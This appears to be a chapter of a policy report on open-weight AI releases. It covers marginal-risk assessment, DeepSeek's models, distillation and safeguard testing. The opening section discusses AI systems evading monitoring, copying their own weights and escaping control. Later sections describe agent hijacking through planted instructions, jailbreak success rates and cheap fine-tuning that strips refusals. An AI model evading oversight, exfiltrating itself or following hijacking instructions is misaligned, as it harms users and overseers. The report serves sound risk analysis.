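The arguments so far mostly concern people misusing AI. Another worry is that AI systems might pursue harmful goals of their own and nobody could stop them. Seger and colleagues described the relevant abilities as more speculative than the risks of misuse. These abilities include evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, and copying the system's own weights to another machine.

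Open release removes some of the barriers. The host of a closed model can shut it down if it behaves dangerously, but no one can shut down every downloaded copy of an open model. An open model also would not have to steal its own weights, because they are already public. If thousands of people run copies, one of them may deliberately or carelessly remove the safeguards and let the model act unsupervised.

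Some people would try to cause harm with a closed model too. In April 2023 an anonymous user built an automated agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It ran on OpenAI's closed models and did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing the account, an option it would not have had if the agent had run on a downloaded model.

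The best counterargument is that developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the first model able to escape control would probably have its first chance to do so inside a company, whether or not the company planned to release the weights. Open models slightly behind the frontier let outside researchers look for warning signs and test remedies. Zuckerberg had this in mind when he classed most of the catastrophic scenarios as unintended harm, which he expected scrutiny to reduce.

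That reply is persuasive about the first dangerous model but not about later ones. If a developer published a model capable of escaping control, people scrutinizing it would have to find the problem before any user triggered it. Published models also give competitors a cheaper starting point, which may lead every developer to hurry and test less, although closed developers also race each other. The evidence from these years did not show how large any of these effects were. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their assessment, calling them speculative, so their conclusions about low risk do not apply here.

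### Measuring marginal risk in six steps

Much of this dispute was hard to resolve because the two sides compared open models with different things. Kapoor and colleagues tried to fix this with a six-step procedure, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time. They worked through the example of using AI to find security flaws in software automatically:

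| Step | What the assessor establishes | Result for automated flaw-finding, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or governments search software for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Attackers have used automated search tools for years and need only one good flaw |
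| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, add several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well people could counter the added risk | Fairly well, since defenders can use the models too and have better access to their own systems |
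| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | It would change if defenders lost access to the best tools, failed to use them, or if better models favoured attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, partly because a closed model offered little extra protection. Programmers have good reasons to ask about flaws in code, so the host of a closed model would struggle to tell which requests came from criminals. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of flawed code, and both identified the problem.

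That was a single, known flaw, so it was weak evidence about whether either model could find new ones in large programs. The result also depended heavily on the sixth step. A later model that was much better at this task would need a new assessment, and an assessor who accepted all the reasoning from 2024 might still reach the opposite conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for someone without skills to produce them of a particular person. These models could run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, and users easily got round the safeguards, whereas closed image generators could at least enforce theirs. Several incidents had already harmed victims. Since nobody could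 withdraw the existing models, Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against sites that distribute either the images or model versions built to make them.

The procedure does not tell a developer whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only threats someone has already thought of. The second limit matters most when a decision cannot be reversed.

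### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each type of misuse people commonly associated with open models. Six of the studies were incomplete. Four gave no evidence about marginal risk, and two gave only some.

The gaps were often in the parts of an attack that don't involve AI. A study of personalised scam emails did not examine how well existing email filters would block them. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not include the cost of running the fake accounts that spread it or examine whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind. The discussion of malware by Seger and colleagues, also on the list, did not describe how common such attacks already were or compare open models with jailbroken closed ones.

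The biology study, from researchers at MIT, caused the most argument. It found that a language model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it did not test what people could learn from a web search. The framework's developers called the study a cautionary tale in a summary published by Stanford HAI. Two early uplift studies that did make the comparison found no significant gain over the internet. Information may also not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

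Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. It found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. It also looked at the law, how platforms detect such images, and the extra work that fakes create for investigators trying to find real children.

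Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it can't show, on its own, that open models have increased the risk. A lack of evidence also can't show that the risk is small, particularly when some of the studies weren't designed to measure it.

This leaves a disagreement about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted firmer evidence before governments restricted open models, because restrictions have downsides too. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the danger before release, because afterwards it would be too late. Özcan and colleagues later sided with Seger's group, arguing that the absence of a catastrophe so far was no evidence of safety. That absence is some evidence that the models already released are safe, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. The sensible burden of proof therefore depends on the worst plausible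 outcome. A government can wait for evidence of harm if a model might produce better spam, but not if it might help start a pandemic.

### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus that people should judge open releases by marginal risk. The main objection is the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk add up. Whether a release rule catches this buildup depends on the baseline it uses to measure risk.

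Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers succeed 2% of the time without any open models, and that each of five new releases raises that rate by one percentage point. The developers have agreed not to publish a model that adds more than two points. If each compares its model with the previous release, all five pass, and the rate reaches 7%. If they compare with the original 2%, the third release fails because it would bring the rate to 5%, three points above the baseline.

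The six steps, read strictly, call for the second comparison. Kapoor and colleagues defined existing risk and existing defences as those that would exist without open models, so an assessor who follows the steps does not count an open model released last month as part of the baseline. But they also allowed other baselines, and a developer that wants to publish its model has an incentive to choose the one that best supports release.

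A fixed baseline also has a weakness. Once four of the models are public, withholding the fifth prevents a rise of only one point, and the developer that withholds it loses users to those that release theirs. Assessors need the moving baseline to measure the effect of a single release and the fixed baseline to track the rise across the whole series. Only an agreement among developers or a government rule can do much about that overall rise, and neither existed in 2024. Özcan and colleagues wrote a year later that one company could freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

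### The NTIA report

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the US Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good.

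NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, including by limiting access to some models if necessary. This was close to the position of Kapoor and colleagues, but it also addressed part of the case for restriction, since a government that monitors risks closely might act before a disaster.

The plan had two weaknesses. NTIA counted weights already in circulation as part of its baseline, so a long series of small increases in risk might never cross a threshold. Monitoring could protect people from a dangerous open model only if the government learned of the danger before release, for instance by testing closed models of similar ability, and the government needed both the authority and the staff to do that. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the government had built much of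 what NTIA proposed.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the largest AI models from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test the models, keep the ability to shut them down and avoid releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

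The bill did not ban open weights, but its early versions seemed to require open developers to shut down copies on other people's computers, which they cannot do. After protests, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. He also shifted responsibility for a modified model to whoever modified it, if they spent at least $10 million on the extra training.

The central difficulty remained, because a developer still had to take reasonable care that its model, including less heavily modified versions, did not enable a catastrophe. If anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards, a court might decide that reasonable care meant not publishing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned that rules making developers responsible for later uses are very hard for open developers to follow.

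Opponents, including Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, said the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that universities and small firms rely on. OpenAI also opposed the bill, mainly because the company wanted federal rules instead. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that a developer who can't make a model reasonably safe against mass casualties should not publish it. Anthropic suggested changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

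Both sides had a point, but SB 1047 would not have affected any open-weight model then available. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. The bill would have applied only to larger future models, which were the ones Seger and colleagues had worried about. Opponents feared it would deter developers from releasing those models, and supporters largely wanted that, at least for models that were truly dangerous. The two sides disagreed about whether developers and courts could identify the dangerous models without discouraging harmless releases.

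The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the open-weight dispute.

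## 2025: DeepSeek and the effect of low-cost labs on safety practice

### What DeepSeek released

The dispute over open weights centred on Meta until DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released two models within a month. On 26 December 2024 it published V3, a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed about as well as the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

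OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning" model four months earlier with o1, a closed model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. On graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%.

R1 was also far cheaper than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), while OpenAI charged $60. Anyone with enough hardware could also download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek. The licence for V3's weights had listed forbidden uses, much like BLOOM's. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and told users they could train other models on R1's answers.

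A week after the release, Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company in US stock market history. Stanford HAI attributed the fall to investors' shock at DeepSeek's efficiency, and noted that most Americans who followed AI had not anticipated the lab's rise.

### What the reported cost leaves out

The press widely reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure covers only V3's final training run, which used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and trial runs with different designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used answers from a separate reasoning model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for that stage are almost certainly too few to include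 that model's training.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Headlines about a $300,000 model therefore left out the cost of V3. DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1 together come to about $5.9 million.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and training data, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. OpenAI's larger open-weight model took a similar 2.1 million hours on a faster chip.

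A newcomer could not have copied DeepSeek for $6 million, because it would also have had to pay for research, staff and failed attempts. But the final training run was cheap enough to weaken rules based on training cost. By the same formulas, V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. The bill would not have covered V3 or R1, although both performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Newsom's objection to judging models by their size and cost looked stronger four months after his veto than when he made it.

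### How DeepSeek lowered the cost

Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with US export controls. The US then banned its sale to China in 2023. Much of DeepSeek's engineering reduced the work each chip had to do or the time it spent waiting for data from other chips.

V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many small parts, only a few of which process any given token. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, about 6%. DeepSeek also compressed the data a model stores about text it has already processed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this reduces the memory needed for that data by up to 93.3%, which makes long conversations much cheaper to serve. During training, DeepSeek stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 and arranged the work so that chips exchanged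 data while they calculated.

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly by trial and error. It set problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and had the model attempt each one 16 times. The training method then scored each attempt against the others:

> score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

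If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the right attempts. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an attempt was. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% to 77.9% of the competition problems.

DeepSeek published R1's training method along with its weights. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all research in 2025 on this kind of training might have drawn on R1 in some way, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. EleutherAI had similarly argued that the GPT-3 paper did more to spread the ability to build such models than releasing the weights would have.

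### Copying abilities through a model's answers

A lab can also acquire abilities from a model whose weights it does not have by training its own model on the other model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek openly used distillation on its own models. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. The smallest model has 1.5 billion weights and can run on a laptop.

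Closed developers accuse Chinese labs of doing the same to them without permission. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways to hide its activity.

DeepSeek denied part of this. Its researchers told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately included any in the last phase of V3's basic training. Sun, who was not defending DeepSeek's interests, found the denial as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees,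 could not be completely sure it was true, but said other labs had got good results with the same method without copying OpenAI. DeepSeek has not published the training data, which would help settle the question.

Some American officials and analysts have claimed more than this evidence supports. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, which the public evidence neither proves nor rules out.

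Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

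Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, account data that matched particular employees, and reports from other companies. It published totals rather than records outsiders could check. It also had a stake in the conclusion, since it competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthened the case for those controls. But the claims are specific, and other American developers have made similar ones, so at least some large-scale copying likely took place.

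Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. Its complaint about the copying concerns false accounts and broken terms of service. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, an awkward question for companies that trained their own models on other people's writing.

The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek equal less than a fifth of its 800,000 examples, while the 13 million attributed to MiniMax equal about sixteen times that number. Even a large set cannot turn a weak model into a frontier one, because the copier needs a capable model to start from. Distillation therefore narrows the gap between models more easily than it closes it.

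Withholding weights therefore protects a model's abilities less well than it protects the weights themselves. It still protects those abilities better than publishing the weights, which makes all of them available to everyone at once. The host can detect and ban suspicious accounts, although sellers of illicit access open new ones, and copying the model's abilities takes a rival time and money.

Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A White House memo of April 2026, described by ASIS International, made the stronger claim that distillation lets foreign labs deliberately remove safeguards. A lab that copies a model loses the original host's filters and account bans, but it can train its own model to refuse harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek both did this, with very different results.

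### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's main body for testing AI models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and the August model V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were the closed GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

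One group of CAISI's tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads while carrying out a task. In these simulations, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading US models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent scam emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. In one test, R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of runs, compared with 4% for the US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

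CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

The evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, a developer who publishes versions of open models with their refusals removed, called the evaluation industrial policy. He objected that some benchmarks were private, so nobody else could repeat them, and that CAISI had counted Chinese propaganda in the answers but not American bias. Both objections are fair, but neither explains the difference between 94% and 8%, particularly since DeepSeek had already reported much the same weakness itself.

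A better reason for caution is that the models were not equally protected. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them without the company's filters. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can do that with their closed models, so outside testers see the model and its host's safeguards together. The figures fairly describe what an attacker would face in each case, but they exaggerate how much less carefully DeepSeek had trained its models. The size of that exaggeration cannot be calculated from a single average for all the American models.

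In 2025, CAISI found that an American model did comparable work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini. By April 2026, however, NIST found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the American model it was compared with on five of seven benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

On 17 September 2025, two weeks before CAISI's report, Guo and colleagues published the R1 paper in Nature. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. The referees asked for more detail on safety, among other things, and DeepSeek supplied a long appendix.

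DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to drug dealing, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its verdicts matched human judgments in over 95% of the cases DeepSeek checked. The table gives the share of answers GPT-4o judged unsafe.

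| Model | Plain questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1's built-in safety was moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. The two models were similar on plain questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

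The filter is a system-level safeguard in which a second model reviews suspicious conversations and withdraws unsafe answers. It worked well on DeepSeek's own service, though it refused 87.3% of the jailbroken questions outright. DeepSeek advised other companies that host R1 to build a similar filter, but someone running R1 at home has no reason to. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had expressed this view in a section heading of *On DeepSeek’s r1*: "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This."

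Qwen2.5 was also an open-weight model from a low-cost lab, but when DeepSeek tested it without a filter, it resisted these jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o did with whatever protection OpenAI provided. R1's weakness was therefore not an inevitable result of being open, low-cost or Chinese. R1 and V3 also started from the same base model, so the difference between 36.4% and 85.9% must come from the later training, in which DeepSeek worked mostly on reasoning. These tests did not measure resistance to tampering. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning could undo R1's protections, and the same is true of Qwen's.

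DeepSeek must have done at least some of this testing after releasing R1, because it compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later. By the time the results appeared, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. A closed developer that found an 85.9% failure rate could have added a filter for every user, but DeepSeek could add one only to its own service.

### Refusals and dangerous capabilities

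Tests like these measure whether a model refuses, but for an open-weight model it matters more what the model could help someone do once it stops refusing. Neither the V3 report nor the Nature paper includes a test of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The Nature paper warns that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans, such as instructions for explosives, more workable, but DeepSeek published no measurement of how much.

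The leading American labs had made such tests a regular part of their releases. OpenAI's policy was to assess each frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and to publish the results. In April 2025 it added a second kind of report on how well its safeguards worked, according to The Decoder. Anthropic published comparable assessments. These companies want to sell their models and ran many of the tests themselves, though outside groups contributed some. They also did not always publish on time. OpenAI released its Deep Research agent on 2 February 2025 and the safety report more than three weeks later. Still, outsiders could read and challenge the results, while DeepSeek published nothing comparable.

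The other low-cost labs differed in what they tested. Moonshot's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model covered resistance to harmful requests but not dangerous capabilities. A year later, when CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, NIST noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

On 27 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1's value for money and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." Four days later, when Reddit users asked whether OpenAI would publish model weights, he said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the top priority. In March OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model, and in August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

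DeepSeek very probably influenced that decision. OpenAI had kept its language models closed for more than five years, through every release of Llama, and changed its position within ten weeks of R1. It did not lower its safety practice to DeepSeek's level. It postponed the release of gpt-oss twice, the second time for more safety tests, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous others could make it. But low-cost labs also affected the result of those tests, because OpenAI judged the added risk of gpt-oss against existing open models, including DeepSeek's.

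OpenAI had already written similar reasoning into policy. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, sets out which tests and safeguards its models need. It allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

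Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, was among the critics. The third condition uses the moving baseline that lets small increases in risk add up, and OpenAI makes the judgement itself. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it would at least let others see OpenAI lower the standard.

The clause does not show that DeepSeek caused OpenAI to lower its standards. Anthropic had added a similar provision to its own safety policy in October 2024, two months before V3. R1 was not the kind of high-risk system the clause describes. In July 2025, three months after writing the clause, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to a product for the first time, as Anthropic had done in May.

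Meta, by contrast, became more cautious about open release. In July 2024 Zuckerberg had called open source the path forward, but a year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason, but Meta's commercial position had also changed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Its April 2025 Llama models were poorly received, and it then spent heavily on hiring researchers for a new lab. Releasing open models had once helped Meta undercut OpenAI, but now it also gave free research to DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models many developers preferred.

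Meta had also published a policy in February 2025, two weeks after R1, on when it would withhold a model. The timing does not show that R1 prompted the policy, because Meta and other companies had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such policies by then. In China, DeepSeek's success encouraged openness. Stanford HAI reported that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing the weights of some of its best ones.

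### Whether cheap releases start a race to the bottom

The evidence from 2025 suggests that low-cost labs pushed some rivals towards publishing weights and lowered the baseline against which those rivals judged their own releases. There is little sign that they made American labs test less than they otherwise would have. The worry is that a lab that tests for three months can lose customers to a cheap open model released with less testing, so the lab and its rivals may spend less time and money on safety.

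Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the best evidence for the stronger claim. Deep Research came out six days later without its safety report, which is consistent with that claim, though OpenAI may have already set the date. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. But those reports used the review for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, as the comparison, so the decline could have begun well before DeepSeek was known outside the field. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic for the same paying customers, so American labs would probably have hurried anyway, though DeepSeek gave them another reason to.

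A stronger test would compare how long each lab spent on safety testing before and after January 2025, adjusting for the kind of model. No lab has published those figures. If testing times fell sharply only at companies that lost business to low-cost models, the case for a race to the bottom would be much stronger.

Defenders of DeepSeek reply that its openness lets outsiders check its claims, which is partly true. CAISI could test the weights without asking permission, and other labs could try out the training recipe. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Tunstall said that without this kind of openness it is very hard to judge whether a system is risky. Yet DeepSeek published the safety appendix eight months after the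 release, and neither the referees nor CAISI could do anything about the copies already in use. Outside testing can also happen alongside a race to the bottom, because exposing poor safety work helps only if customers or governments act on the findings. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report.

The gap in safety work in 2025 may also have reflected DeepSeek's youth rather than a deliberate strategy. High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023. OpenAI, founded in 2015, did not publish its first Preparedness Framework until December 2023. On this view, the low-cost labs will take up safety work as they grow, acquire large business customers and face more scrutiny.

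The record so far gives this view modest support. Security did not improve steadily during 2025, since CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 more secure than its V3.1, which came out three months later. In early 2026 NIST still described DeepSeek's models as more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones. But by July 2026 it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models, though not as well as closed American ones. Late in the year, both Z.ai and DeepSeek wrote conditions for releasing weights.

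But how much safety work a lab should do depends on how much harm its models could do, not on the lab's age. For most of OpenAI's first eight years, its models could do little harm. DeepSeek came close to the frontier in under two years, partly by learning from others' published work, and any lab that follows the same route will also have a powerful model before it has had time to mature.

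## Mid-2025 onward: testing and building safeguards that survive download

People who download a model can run it without its developer's filters and monitoring, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights, where users can try to remove it. From mid-2025, some researchers measured how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, while others tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

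### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Three months after Meta released Llama 2, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that researchers had cut the refusal rate of the largest chat version to about 1% for less than $200, while the model kept its general abilities. In July 2024, *Badllama 3* reported that safety training could be removed from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The same kind of job had taken hundreds of chip-hours in 2022.

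Many people who want such a model don't even have to pay that. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that others have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on their own harmless documents.

Refusals are fragile because refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. The model acquires most of its knowledge earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. An attacker only has to change the responses, which takes far less training than teaching the model the subject would. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing an ability from a pretrained model is extremely hard.

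A developer can therefore test the model with its refusals removed to see how much harm it could do, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took the first approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

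OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one at biology relevant to weapons, with web access, and the other at hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems improving themselves, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a dangerous level.

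OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The main reference point was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
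|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access |
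| Hacking competition problems | Worse | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking than with biology. In simulated computer networks, where a model had to carry out a long series of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional-level problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a downloaded program for flaws, but probably not on someone else's network without being noticed.

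OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities available in open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### What the comparison with rivals can justify

The finding about open rivals is weaker than it sounds. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, but that comparison used gpt-oss as released, without web access. After the adversarial fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the study. Part of its lead came from OpenAI not fine-tuning the rivals in the same way, which underestimated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI did not compare what an attacker could achieve by spending the same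 budget on either gpt-oss or R1, which would have been the most useful test.

The result also depended on what other companies had released. If OpenAI had tested the same weights a year earlier, before R1 and Kimi K2, it would have found no comparable open model, and the release would have appeared to add much more risk.

As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models thoroughly with the safeguards removed. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to other open-weight models, which on this evidence had been tested less carefully.

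Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that small increases across many releases could add up to a dangerous level and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The fixed threshold avoids this problem, so the case for releasing gpt-oss depends mostly on it.

But the threshold result is also limited to what OpenAI's staff achieved in mid-2025 with fairly small datasets and simple tools, and the weights will remain available as attackers' methods improve. Still, OpenAI used its best training techniques, which few attackers could match at the time, so there was some margin for error. The release was reasonable on that evidence.

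### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, was the most detailed test yet of the second approach. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so an attacker would have to teach the model the subject rather than just get it to stop refusing.

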